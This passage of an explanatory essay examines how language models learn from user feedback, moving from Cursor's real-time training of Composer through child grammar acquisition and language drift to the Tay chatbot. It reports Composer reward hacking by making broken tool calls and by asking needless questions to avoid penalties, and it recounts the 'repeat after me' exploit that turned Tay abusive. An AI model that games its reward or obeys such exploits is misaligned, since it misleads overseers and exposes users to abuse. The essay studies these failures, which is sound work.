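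Wang and colleagues limited the method to keep training stable. A hint can change some word probabilities so sharply that the updates become erratic, so when several hints are available, the program picks the one that changes the assistant's most probable words least. In a test with a larger model, combining scores with hints chosen this way took about 12 sessions to reach the goal, compared with about 16 for scores with randomly chosen hints or scores alone.

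In the main test, a language model played three users: a student who wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted the sessions until the assistant began a run of three sessions in which its first reply satisfied the user. When all three users trained one shared model, this took an average of 10.3 sessions with both scores and hints, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Training on hints alone was probably slow because many user reactions don't contain a hint.

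When each user trained a separate model, the combined method lost its advantage over simpler methods. It needed 15.0 sessions, while Mem0, a memory system that leaves the weights unchanged, needed 15.1. For lessons about only one person, keeping notes may work as well as training. The preferences tested were also easy to check automatically, whereas real users' wishes are often vaguer.

The August 2026 study of shopping assistants also found two kinds of feedback, with different uses, in real customer logs from the Chinese retailer JD.com. The evaluative feedback came from purchases. The assistant earned a higher reward for placing the product the customer eventually bought nearer the top of its list. The directive feedback came from customers' follow-up remarks. A copy of the model received the remark and an explanation of what had gone wrong, and the assistant learned to match the copy's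 word choices.

| Training | Bought product ranked first | Customer's problem resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Remarks only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then remarks | 42.1% | 60.2% |

Training on purchases mostly improved the ranking, and training on remarks mostly improved the replies. This is partly due to the experiment's design, because each kind of training targeted what one of the two tests measures. The second column also depends on a language model that both interpreted the customers' remarks and graded the new replies. Neither kind of feedback did much damage to what the assistant learned from the other, and the assistant trained on both did best overall.

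*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* also tried training the assistant simply to imitate good replies from the logs. The resulting assistant ranked the product the shopper bought first 28.7 percent of the time and resolved only 40.6 percent of the problems, far fewer than before training. The researchers blame the logs, which recorded the assistant's replies but not the reasoning behind them.

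Companies have started to use hints to train commercial products. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI model, Composer, that can write and change code. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, the company trained that version partly with short hints placed where the model had gone wrong. If Composer tried to use a tool that didn't exist, for example, the hint listed the tools that did. One mistake among hundreds of correct steps would barely have changed the reward for the whole task. Cursor, not its users, supplied the hints.

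### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor also trains Composer on the reactions of people using it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which it uses to update all the model's weights. Before releasing the new version, Cursor tests it on a set of coding tasks to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse at something. The cycle takes about five hours, so people may use several versions of Composer in one day.

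The speed matters because the policy-gradient rule uses the probabilities of the model being trained, so it works best on replies that model has just produced. Reactions to last month's version are about replies the current version may no longer give. Jackson and colleagues add that training on old replies would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, they need large batches of reactions because individual reactions are so noisy.

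Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The newly trained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3 percent faster. These gains are small, and Cursor published no margins of error. Cursor also bases part of the reward on the model's edits, so the first figure may partly measure what the training directly rewarded. Small gains could still add up with a new version every few hours.

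Composer also found ways to avoid bad ratings without doing better work, which is known as reward hacking. For example, Cursor originally threw out any training example in which Composer incorrectly called a tool, such as one for reading files or running commands. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. The policy-gradient rule suggests how this could happen without any planning. Each negative reward for a failed attempt makes real attempts less likely and shifts some of their probability to the alternatives, including broken calls, which never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

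In the other hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Programmers often want such questions when a request is unclear. But the reward never made asking a worse choice than editing, and the share of replies in which Composer changed any code began to drop steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

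Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be noticed when the feedback comes from real users. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people with work to do will notice that the work isn't done. This is plausible for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works, but less reassuring for people who can't see the result, like the customers with the failed bookings.

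Even users who notice a failure may not complain. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on simulated users' reactions. Three of five collapsed after the program wrongly counted polite thanks as success.

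## Which parts of language reward can teach

Cobot's users taught it when to start a roll call, and Cursor's customers taught Composer to make edits they would keep. Neither program learned English this way. Goertzel's parrot would have to learn grammar, the meanings of words and when to use them from its users' rewards.

The linguist Noam Chomsky used the word "competence" for what people know about the grammar of their language, as opposed to what they happen to say when tired or distracted. Much of this knowledge is unconscious. Dupre explains one of Chomsky's examples in *Innateness and Language*. English speakers turn "The man is tall" into a question by moving "is" to the front. "The man who is tall is in the room" contains "is" twice, and speakers move the second one, which belongs to the main clause, to form "Is the man who is tall in the room?" Moving the first "is" would be a simpler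 rule, but it produces "Is the man who tall is in the room?" Children don't make that mistake, though few adults could state the rule that avoids it.

Dell Hymes, a linguist and anthropologist, thought this definition of competence was too narrow. Children also learn when to speak, when to keep quiet, and what they can say to whom. Hymes called this wider knowledge communicative competence. For example, a defendant who greets the judge with "All right, mate?" is using correct grammar but is too informal for a courtroom. Knowledge of facts about the world is separate, though votes can change a model's factual beliefs too.

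### What parents react to

Psychologists have long argued over whether parents' reactions can teach children grammar. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported that parents' approval depended more on whether a child's statement was true than on whether it was grammatical. A child who points at a dog and says "that a doggie" is likely to hear "yes", while one who points at a cat and says "that is a dog" is likely to hear "no". In *Brown & Hanlon revisited* (1984), Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman found the same pattern in 40 pairs of mothers and their two- to five-year-old children.

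Demetras, Post and Snow (1986), in *Feedback to first language learners*, recorded four mothers at home with their two-year-olds and classified the mothers' replies. On average, the mothers explicitly approved of what the child had said in 15 percent of replies and corrected it in 3 percent. All of these reactions were about meaning or truth, except when one mother approved of her child's saying "please". She was teaching appropriate use of language, which is part of competence as Hymes defines it but not as Chomsky does. A more typical reaction came from a mother whose child said "orange juice". She answered, "No. That one's not orange."

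The mothers' other replies revealed more about how well the child had spoken. They usually continued the conversation after a well-formed utterance, while three of the four most often asked a clarification question after a faulty one. Demetras and colleagues counted mispronounced and badly chosen words as faults, so these questions weren't always about grammar. A much larger study of transcripts, *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* by Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2023), looked specifically at grammar. Parents were more likely to acknowledge grammatical utterances, with words like "okay", and to ask for clarification after ungrammatical ones. After such a question, the children's next attempts tended to be more grammatical.

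A clarification question shows that something went wrong, but not what. One boy in the 1986 study said "hat", and his mother asked, "She has a hat on?" She may have misunderstood the word, the grammar or why he said it. Six judges tried to identify the kind of error that had prompted each of the mothers' replies. They could recognise mispronunciations, such as "evelator" for "elevator", but couldn't reliably tell the other kinds apart. A developer has the same difficulty working out what prompted a thumbs-down on a long answer.

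Some replies contain the correct version of what the child said. When a child said "some-by-body took it outside", the mother replied, "Somebody took it outside." Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark argued in 2003 that these reformulations, which keep the child's meaning and correct the form, give children negative evidence, meaning information about what their language does not allow. A reformulation is a kind of directive feedback, but the child has to notice the difference between the two versions, and parents also repeat things the child said correctly.

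Other mistakes probably get little reaction. Young English speakers often leave out "to", as in "I want go". *Can Infinitival to Omissions and Provisions Be Primed?* points out that adults easily understand such sentences and so probably rarely correct them, which may help explain why many children keep making the mistake for months. Goertzel's parrot would have the same problem. If its owner gives it the ball when it says "want ball", that response gives it no reason to learn the rest of the sentence.

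### Learning without correction

In 1967, E. Mark Gold published a mathematical result that seemed to show that language learners need correction. He asked whether a learner who hears only correct sentences could eventually settle on the right grammar.

Suppose the learner knows that its language is one of an endless list. The first language allows at most one "very" before "big", the second allows at most two, and so on, and the list also includes a language with no limit. If the learner guesses a limit that is too low, it will eventually hear a sentence that proves it wrong. But to learn the language with no limit, it must at some point decide that there is no limit. Suppose it does this after hearing a sentence with five. Everything it has heard could also have come from the language with a limit of five, and if so, it will never hear a sentence that exposes the mistake. A teacher could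 expose it by rejecting a sentence with six.

As *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* explains, Gold proved that learners face this obstacle with whole classes of formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by precise rules. Gold also noticed the awkward fact that studies suggested children learn mostly from correct examples and tend to ignore corrections.

Chomsky's followers concluded that children must be born with knowledge or constraints that rule out most possible grammars. Dupre supports this view with another example. English speakers can turn "Selim will sell his car" into "What will Selim sell?", but they know they can't turn "Selim will sell his car and his bike" into "What will Selim sell and his bike?" It is hard to believe that all their parents corrected them for saying this. The argument holds even if parents sometimes correct grammar, because if just one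 child learns a rule without useful feedback about it, something other than feedback must explain how.

Critics of this view reply that Gold set an unusually hard test, in which the learner has to succeed even if someone chooses the order of the sentences to mislead it, and a nearly correct answer counts as a failure. Real learners can also treat the absence of a sentence as evidence. A child who has heard "very big" thousands of times, but never with six "very"s, has some reason to think that people don't say that. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, explain that this inference works only if the learner assumes that the sentences it hears are a sample of the grammatical ones. Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, showed that a general-purpose learning program with no built-in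 grammar could acquire key pieces of natural language from relatively few sentences.

Chomsky's followers and these critics both explain language learning without relying on parents to correct grammar. Researchers who study communicative feedback think it matters more than either group allows, because parents signal misunderstanding far more often than they say "wrong". Their case is weakest on what children learn from the signal, since a child who improves a sentence straight after a question may not have learned anything that lasts. Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues found that mothers repeated two-year-olds' ungrammatical sentences more often than their grammatical ones, but left open whether children could use the difference.

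Language models have largely shown that a machine doesn't need correction to learn grammar. They learn it from text alone during pre-training, as Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) note in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*. Pre-training also uses the absence of a word as evidence, because each time the model sees which word came next, the update lowers the probability of words that could have come next but didn't.

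However, the models need far more language than children do. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) puts the training text of a large model at about 10 trillion words, while most children have heard no more than 100 million by age 12. Feedback may be one reason children can manage with so much less.

### Did reward improve the grammar of small models?

Experimenters can't ethically give one group of children only praise and another only questions, but they can train small language models this way. In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi trained language models on adults' speech to children. They then built a reward model to predict whether a parent would respond to a sentence with a clarification question, and rewarded the language models for sentences it predicted would not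 prompt one. The language models' sentences became more grammatical, but their scores on grammar tests did not improve.

These tests use minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one contains a grammatical error. The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. BLiMP, the best-known test of this kind, covers many rules of English.

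In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) extended the method to other reactions. They used transcripts of real families to train a separate reward model for each kind of reaction. They then measured how much each reward changed the chance that a language model's sentence was grammatical, as judged by an automatic classifier. The table gives the changes in percentage points for models that had first learned from 1 million or 10 million words.

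| Parental reaction that earned reward | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence pattern | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Not needing to ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledging ("okay", "yeah") | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Responding warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Staying close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The gains from acknowledgement were too small to distinguish from chance. The most useful reaction was reusing the child's sentence pattern, which parents probably don't think of as feedback. For example, a child says "I eat", and the parent answers "Mommy eats too", which also has a pronoun or noun followed by a verb. Parents speak grammatically, so they are more likely to reuse a child's pattern when it is correct.

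Replies that stayed close to the child's meaning had the opposite effect, possibly because of reformulations. A parent who corrects "he a lion" to "he is a lion" stays very close to what the child meant. The researchers reduced the parent's words to a number for closeness, which left out the correction, so a reward model that uses only that number would give the faulty sentence a high score.

Warmth is the reaction in the table that most resembles a thumbs-up. Models rewarded for it produced longer sentences, which give more opportunities for error, but their grammar got worse even after the researchers accounted for length. Parents respond warmly to many things besides grammar, and chatbot users probably do too.

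None of these rewards reliably improved the models' scores on minimal pairs. A reward that directly targeted grammatical errors did, which suggests that the training method itself can improve them. But this result overstates how well the method works, because the researchers built that reward from the same sets of sentence pairs that the tests use.

A model can produce more grammatical sentences by relying more on patterns it has already mastered, without learning any new grammar. For example, a model that more often produces correct sentences such as "He is a turtle" and "I am a monkey" may know no more about forming questions. The researchers consider this explanation plausible but unproven because the tests cover only some of the errors that children and small models make.

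Other researchers have tried rewards in the BabyLM challenge, a contest for models that learn from roughly as much language as a child hears. Its 2025 call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 3*, included a track for learning through interaction. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and adults. They then rewarded it for answering an adult as a larger model playing a child would, or for answers to which a larger model gave a high rating or a high probability. The model scored 56.1 percent on BLiMP before this training and between 55.1 and 56.4 percent after it, depending on the reward. The contest's baseline model scored 72.2 percent.

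Padovani and colleagues had more success using Direct Preference Optimization on pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply was what a child had said next, and the other came from a random point in the transcripts. The model's accuracy on new pairs of the same kind rose from 64.3 to 68.4 percent, but its BLiMP score did not improve. The model had become slightly better at recognising which reply fits a conversation, which is part of competence in Hymes's sense.

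Stöpler and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Goertzel's parrot, rewarding a model for being understood. A "speaker" model summarises a passage. A "listener" model, which sees only the summary, answers a question about the passage, and the speaker's reward depends on how closely the answer matches the correct one.

The researchers first checked whether this reward contained any information about grammar by giving the listener damaged versions of the passages. Scrambling the words within each sentence made the listener's answers worse, and more scrambling made them worse still. Removing all the small grammatical words, such as "the" and "of", made only a minor difference, much as a parent can still understand a child who says "I want go".

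Then they tried to train speakers. Four models trained on only a modest amount of text never increased their reward, and their output soon turned into nonsense. A fully pre-trained model did learn to write more useful summaries, largely by making them longer, but its grammar didn't improve on either of the researchers' two measures. Training lasted only 240 steps, and the model's BLiMP scores were close to chance before it began. A better model trained for longer might still learn some grammar from being understood.

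### Teaching words

Word meanings should be easier to teach than grammar rules, because the listener's response often shows what they took a word to mean. If an owner hears "ball" and brings a hat, they have shown that they misunderstood that word. In *Babysit a Language Model from Scratch* (2024), Ma, Wang and Chai alternated between training a small model on text in the ordinary way and rewarding it based on how its writing compared with a more advanced model's. According to Padovani and colleagues, the small model learned words better than models trained only on text.

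*Wubble World* (Hewlett, Hoversten and colleagues, 2007) describes a game from the University of Southern California in which children taught words to virtual creatures called wubbles. A child might type "Go to the right of the green cylinder" to a wubble that hasn't learned "green", "cylinder" or "to the right of". The wubble asks about them, and the child answers by typing or by clicking on the right object. For each word, the program keeps a set of weights for every colour, size and shape, and each answer raises the weights of the features that the chosen object has. If the child calls several cylinders of different colours "cylinder", the weight for their shape soon rises above the weights for their colours.

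The program started with a parser, which identifies the parts of a sentence, and a few verbs, so the children did not have to teach grammar. Hewlett and colleagues were uncomfortable about this and hoped a later version might learn grammar as well. The feedback was also directive, because a child who clicked on the green cylinder showed the wubble the right answer.

*Learning and Playing in Wubble World* (Kerr, Cohen and Chang, 2008) describes a test of the game with ten children aged 11 to 14. The researchers pooled all the children's lessons, much as Goertzel's flock would, and collected 957 sentences that used at least one of 23 chosen words. For each word, they measured the distance between the meaning the program had learned and an ideal one. The average distance fell as the lessons accumulated.

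The program's learned meaning of "blue" improved quickly and then slowly got worse. The last eight of its 17 examples were objects of the same size, so the program came to treat size as part of the meaning. Every example was correct and the children weren't trying to mislead the program, but they hadn't shown it enough variety.

The other failure was harder to fix. One girl kept trying to teach her wubble the word "end" with instructions such as "move to the end of the orange cubes". The program could describe an object only by its colour, size and shape, so it had no way to represent a place at the end of a row. The nearest object to each of the two places she meant happened to be short and orange, so the wubble learned that "end" meant something short and orange. The girl thought she had succeeded until the researchers talked to her afterwards. If she had been giving rewards, she would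 probably have rewarded the wrong meaning, because the wubble went to roughly the right place and she had no reason to suspect a mistake.

A modern language model can represent relations such as "at the end of", so it wouldn't fail for the same reason. But it can still do what the user wanted for the wrong reason, and a satisfied user can't tell when this happens.

*Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016) describes SHRDLURN, a game played with a program that starts with no language. The player has to turn one arrangement of coloured blocks into another, but only the program can move them. The player types an instruction, the program lists possible results with the most likely first, and the player picks the intended one. The program then uses that choice to update the meanings it assigns to the player's words.

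One hundred people played. They could give instructions in any language, because the program had no more built-in information about English than about any other. Some players used a language other than English or invented a shorthand. Players did better when they always used the same word for the same thing, because synonyms gave the program more to learn without helping to move any blocks. By the end, a successful player and the program shared a small language that a newcomer might not have understood.

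### How a useful code stops being English

A private language is useful in a game of blocks, but it is a problem for a machine that is supposed to learn English. If two parties earn rewards only for completing a task together, they can gradually move from the language they started with to a code that works for them. Researchers call this language drift, or semantic drift when the words stay the same but their meanings change.

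Suppose a parrot says "ba" and its owner, who has learned what it wants, fetches the ball. "Ba" then earns as much reward as "ball". Some days the parrot manages only "b", and the owner fetches the ball for that too. If shorter sounds take less effort, the parrot will come to prefer them. Even though the owner has been sincere and helpful throughout, the parrot ends up with requests that work on the owner but sound like gibberish to a visitor.

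People can co-operate with little shared language. In another version of Wubble World, a child controlled a wubble while a graduate student in another room secretly controlled a dragon, and the two had to work together. In one trial, Kerr and colleagues replaced the words the child typed with nonsense words. The student could still guess what the child meant because their shared goal was clear. Rewarding task completion would have meant rewarding the nonsense as successful communication.

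Stöpler and colleagues explain that the risk is greatest when speaker and listener learn together, since each can adapt to the other's mistakes. They therefore kept their listener fixed, which mostly prevents words from changing their meanings because the listener still expects ordinary English. But a speaker can also learn to exploit a fixed listener's quirks, for example by repeating a meaningless phrase that happens to earn a reward.

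Even with a fixed listener, the speaker's English changed when the researchers subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The more weight they gave the penalty, the more the speaker dropped small grammatical words and kept the ones that carried most of the information. In an earlier test, the listener had barely needed those small words, so the speaker could earn more reward by leaving them out.

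The researchers largely prevented this by basing the penalty on how improbable the speaker's summary was under the listener's model of English, rather than on its length. A sentence with missing words is short but improbable, so dropping words no longer helped the speaker. A chatbot's anchor discourages drift in a similar way. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi also used an anchor, along with other safeguards against drift. A parrot that learned all its English from reward would have no earlier English to use as an anchor.

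Having many users should also help. If one parrot's "ba" spread to the whole flock, most owners wouldn't understand it, and the parrots would stop getting balls for saying it. But this might not prevent a slow change, because owners can learn too. If every parrot shortened its words a little each month, the owners might keep up without noticing, as parents learn to understand their toddlers.

Whether the parrot's "ba" is a mistake depends on the standard. By Goertzel's standard, "ba" is a good word as long as it brings the ball. *Instituting interaction* describes the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that a child at first cares only about what its sounds achieve, and begins to grasp meaning when it becomes aware that a word can be wrong. For Davidson, a word isn't wrong merely because it failed to work on some occasion. Rewarding success can teach the difference between a word that works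 and the right word only if the wrong word fails often enough.

### When to say it

People often react to inappropriate language even when they understand it. Parents who let "I want go" pass may still insist on "please". Users' reactions may therefore teach an AI more about appropriateness than about grammar.

Examples alone may be a poor way to teach language use. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) reports only limited gains when a small model learned from a larger model's replies without continuing feedback on its own replies. The researchers suggest that such examples show the model suitable things to say, but not when or why to say them.

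Reactions must come from enough different situations to teach when a remark is welcome. A joke that makes a group of friends laugh may offend a customer, and a parrot that has met only the friends will learn that the joke is always welcome. A language model takes the earlier conversation into account when it chooses a reply, so it could learn to swear with one kind of user and not with another. But it would need rewards from both, and some sign in the conversation of which kind it was talking to. If the developer averages the rewards without that information, the model can learn only how welcome the joke is overall.

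IBM's Watson, the system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, learned slang but couldn't tell which words were polite. Techdirt's *IBM Researcher Feeds Watson Supercomputer The 'Urban Dictionary'; Very Quickly Regrets It*, from January 2013, describes how a researcher named Brown had tried to teach it slang two years earlier. Urban Dictionary, a website of slang definitions, contains harmless abbreviations such as "OMG" along with a great deal of profanity. In one test, Watson used the word "bullshit" in an answer to a researcher, and it may well have used it correctly. Brown's team of 35 built a filter to stop Watson swearing and deleted the dictionary from its memory, so it lost the harmless slang as well.

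## Whether pranksters would still teach a machine to speak well

Goertzel expected some people to teach the virtual parrots obscene and ridiculous things. He replied that pranksters, too, have more fun with a parrot they can understand. The argument has four steps:

1. Pranksters reward whatever amuses them.
2. Speech they can understand amuses them more than noise does.
3. Their rewards therefore favour speech that people can understand.
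4. The crowd as a whole, pranksters included, therefore still teaches the parrots good language.

This applies only to people who misteach for fun. A malicious user who wanted to make the parrots useless would reward noise even if it was dull.

### What pranksters find funny

Pranksters don't always reward what amuses them. Someone who baits a chatbot in public often wants a reaction from other people, and can get one by posting a screenshot, without rewarding the chatbot. Hostile users of BlenderBot 3 liked a smaller share of its replies than other users did. Pranksters can also reward a reply before it becomes funny. Someone teaching a parrot to insult visitors might give it treats through several dull practice sessions and laugh only when the visitors arrive.

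There is better evidence that pranksters prefer speech they can understand. In LambdaMOO, people gagged the Cockatoo, which repeated whatever it overheard, and they seemed to ignore Cobot's senseless quotations. Study Breaks' *The TayTweets Debacle Is Proof of the Internet's Hopelessness* describes two online votes from 2012. Users of the message board 4chan voted Kim Jong Un to the top of *Time* magazine's readers' poll for Person of the Year, then arranged the runners-up so that their initials spelled a message about gas chambers. When Mountain Dew asked the public to name an apple-flavoured drink, "Hitler did nothing wrong" topped the list. The pranksters could have voted for random letters, but they chose a grammatical sentence, presumably because it would shock anyone who read it.

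Users may sometimes reward nonsense because they find it funny. If a bank's chatbot answered a complaint about fees with a recipe for soup, most people would be amused, though the customer would not. This humour depends on surprise, so if the chatbot talked about soup all day, people would probably stop laughing and stop rewarding it. A private joke can last longer. A group of friends might teach their parrot to answer every question with "Tuesday" and keep enjoying the confusion of visitors who don't know why.

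Much of the funniest nonsense is grammatical. When someone asked Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it gave an absurd but grammatical answer: "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that investigated Tay, points out that readers often overlook such mistakes in short sentences or supply a reasonable meaning themselves, as adults do with small children. An amused user may therefore reward a machine that uses words wrongly.

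### Clear speech and clean speech

Even if pranksters always preferred speech they could understand, they might not teach the machine good language. A clear obscenity is as easy to understand as a clear request, so a preference for clarity gives the machine no reason to choose the request.

Take the parrot that wants its ball. It asks clearly with probability 0.6, garbles the request with probability 0.3 and shouts an obscenity with probability 0.1. This time, 10 percent of its listeners are pranksters, who give +1 to half of the obscene replies they hear and ignore everything else. The other 90 percent are helpers, but they react to only 2 percent of replies, giving +1 to clear requests and −1 to garbled and obscene ones. If silence counts as zero, the average reward for an obscene reply is

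0.1 × 0.5 × (+1) + 0.9 × 0.02 × (−1) = 0.050 − 0.018 = +0.032

Only helpers react to the other replies, so a clear request gets an average reward of +0.018 and a garbled one −0.018. The table shows the result of training with an anchor of β = 0.01. The anchor has to be this weak because the rewards are so small that the probabilities would hardly move at β = 0.1.

| Reply | Probability before | Average reward | Probability after |
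|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | +0.018 | 59% |
| Garbled | 30% | −0.018 | 1% |
| Obscene | 10% | +0.032 | 40% |

Goertzel's argument holds for the garbled requests. The share of replies that people can understand rises from 70 to 99 percent despite the pranksters. But the parrot now swears four times as often, and without an anchor it would eventually swear almost every time, because obscenity earns the highest reward.

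Helpers outnumber pranksters nine to one in this example and cast 78 percent of all the votes. But pranksters cast 74 percent of the votes on obscene replies, because they are 25 times as likely as helpers to react to one.

Small changes in these numbers can reverse the outcome. If helpers reacted to 3 percent of replies instead of 2, a clear request would earn slightly more than an obscenity. The parrot would end up asking clearly about 90 percent of the time, and swearing would stay at about 10 percent instead of spreading. Real voting rates range from under 1 percent for Google's coding assistant to just over 4 percent for BlenderBot 3, but how often pranksters would vote is a guess.

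The result also depends on how the developer treats users who don't vote. If the developer trains a reward model to predict the average vote among people who do vote, a clear request scores +1 and an obscenity only +0.47, so training favors clear requests even though helpers rarely vote.

The pranksters' sense of humour matters most, because the parrot learns to speak clearly only if they don't find its garbling funny. If they rewarded half of the garbled requests and ignored the obscenities, the original example would end with 67 percent garbled requests, 33 percent clear ones and almost no swearing.

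Goertzel's design offers a partial defence. His parrots share their English but keep their own habits, so a prankster's parrot might swear at home while the rest of the flock learned only what the word means. For this to work, the system would have to recognise that a treat for swearing should change only that parrot's habits. A chatbot that learns from everyone's votes with a single set of weights does not separate individual habits from shared language.

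### When a crowd is wise

Goertzel also appealed to the wisdom of crowds, the idea that many people's combined judgement can be better than any one person's. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out a simple case in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a reply is good English, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time.

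Majority voting is much less reliable when pranksters coordinate. Suppose 20 of the 101 voters follow instructions from a message board and all vote the wrong way. The other 81 judge as well as before, but the majority is right only about a third of the time. If the same 20 people voted at random, the majority would be right about 95 percent of the time. Pranksters can therefore do much more damage by agreeing on one joke than by each pursuing their own. They don't have to plan this, since people who find the same things funny will vote alike.

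Most of the people who vote on each kind of reply must also be sincere. In the parrot example, helpers cast only 26 percent of the votes on obscenities, so a majority of 101 such votes would almost always approve of swearing. Adding voters in the same proportions would only make the wrong answer more certain, so having millions of users doesn't help if the people who react to swearing are mostly those who enjoy it.

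### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging apps, Kik and GroupMe. The company wanted to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, and gave Tay the style of a 19-year-old woman. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, writes in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that some 40 million people in China were already using a similar chatbot, XiaoIce. Before releasing Tay, Microsoft added filters, tested it with varied groups of users and stress-tested it.

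Exploring Possibility Space reconstructed much of that day from tweets and message boards. A 4chan thread about Tay started at 11:00, and its users tried to provoke the chatbot for nearly six hours without corrupting it. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would obey the command "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan.

BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark. When Tay declined to comment, the user turned to "repeat after me". People also sent Tay a picture of Hitler to exploit a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and added a caption.

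Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours before Microsoft took it offline, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. A spokesperson told eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* that users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which might refer to the repeating or the captions. Lee apologised on 25 March, blaming a coordinated attack on a "vulnerability" and admitting a "critical oversight", but did not identify the flaw. Five days later, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and it posted about drugs.

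### Did Tay learn anything?

Tay's tweets show that it repeated abuse on request. Many reports also say that the abuse changed how it talked to everyone else. PromptRiskDB reproduces an entry from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry states as fact that attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's data and that Tay then used abusive language unprompted with innocent users.

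Exploring Possibility Space first made a similar claim, but withdrew it after a search found no cases in which Tay later reused text that someone had made it repeat. The search could have missed some, since Microsoft was deleting the worst tweets and the search was done without access to Tay's code. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* also argues that Tay learned nothing from the attack. It notes that out of nearly 100,000 tweets, *The Guardian* could offer only a couple of illogical exchanges as evidence of bad learning, including the one about Ricky Gervais.

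Some offensive tweets were not repetitions, however. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes Tay calling feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also saying "i love feminism now", all within 15 hours. Tay also called the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner "a stunning, beautiful woman" and denied that she was a real woman. According to the report, nobody had asked Tay to repeat either remark. Wikipedia reports that Tay said the Holocaust "was made up".

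Trolls may have taught Tay to say these things, but they could also have come from the public data Microsoft used to build it. A program that draws on many people's remarks about feminism will contradict itself even if nobody from 4chan interferes. Exploring Possibility Space gives a similar explanation for the Gervais tweet: the program had probably linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism in its existing text and fitted them into a familiar sentence pattern.

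To find out whether the attack changed Tay, someone would have had to ask it the same neutral questions before and after, from accounts that had taken no part in the attack. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Microsoft released no details of the model, so outsiders could only guess how it worked. An engineer wrote on the blog Smerity that Tay was probably a neural network that read the previous tweets and wrote a reply one word at a time. An anonymous commenter on the blog Exploring Possibility Space, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine. Some of Tay's replies were certainly scripted, such as those about Eric Garner, who died after a police officer put him in a chokehold. "Repeat after me" may have been another script, since an older chatbot, ALICE, had a rule for the same phrase.

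Microsoft was vague about how Tay would learn. Before the launch, the Microsoft researcher Kati London told BuzzFeed News, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets." Tay's website said the same and added that the experience would become "more personalized for you", as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) reports. Personalization sounds like local learning, which would affect only the user who taught it. Lee wrote that the company expected the AI to get better through more interaction, but this could have meant that engineers would study the conversations and retrain it later.

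None of these accounts describes a way for users to reward Tay, so its failure doesn't test Goertzel's argument about reward. It does support his view of what pranksters enjoy, because when they had a machine that would say anything, they made it say things other people could understand. Twitter also rewarded them with an audience, as *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017), a Harvard student essay, points out. The essay suggests letting such a chatbot learn only from private messages.

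XiaoIce had many more users and caused no comparable scandal. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, attributes this to censorship of the Chinese internet, where the authorities would probably have stopped anyone who tried the same thing. If so, XiaoIce's lack of offensive language is weak evidence for the wisdom of crowds, because censors had already silenced some users.

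### Echo, mirroring, imitation and reward

When people say that a chatbot "learned" to swear from its users, they could mean any of four processes:

| Process | What the user does | What changes | Who may hear the result later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Asks the system to repeat something | Nothing lasting | Nobody, unless they ask too |
| Mirroring | Talks to the system in a certain way | The conversation that the system uses as input | The people in that conversation |
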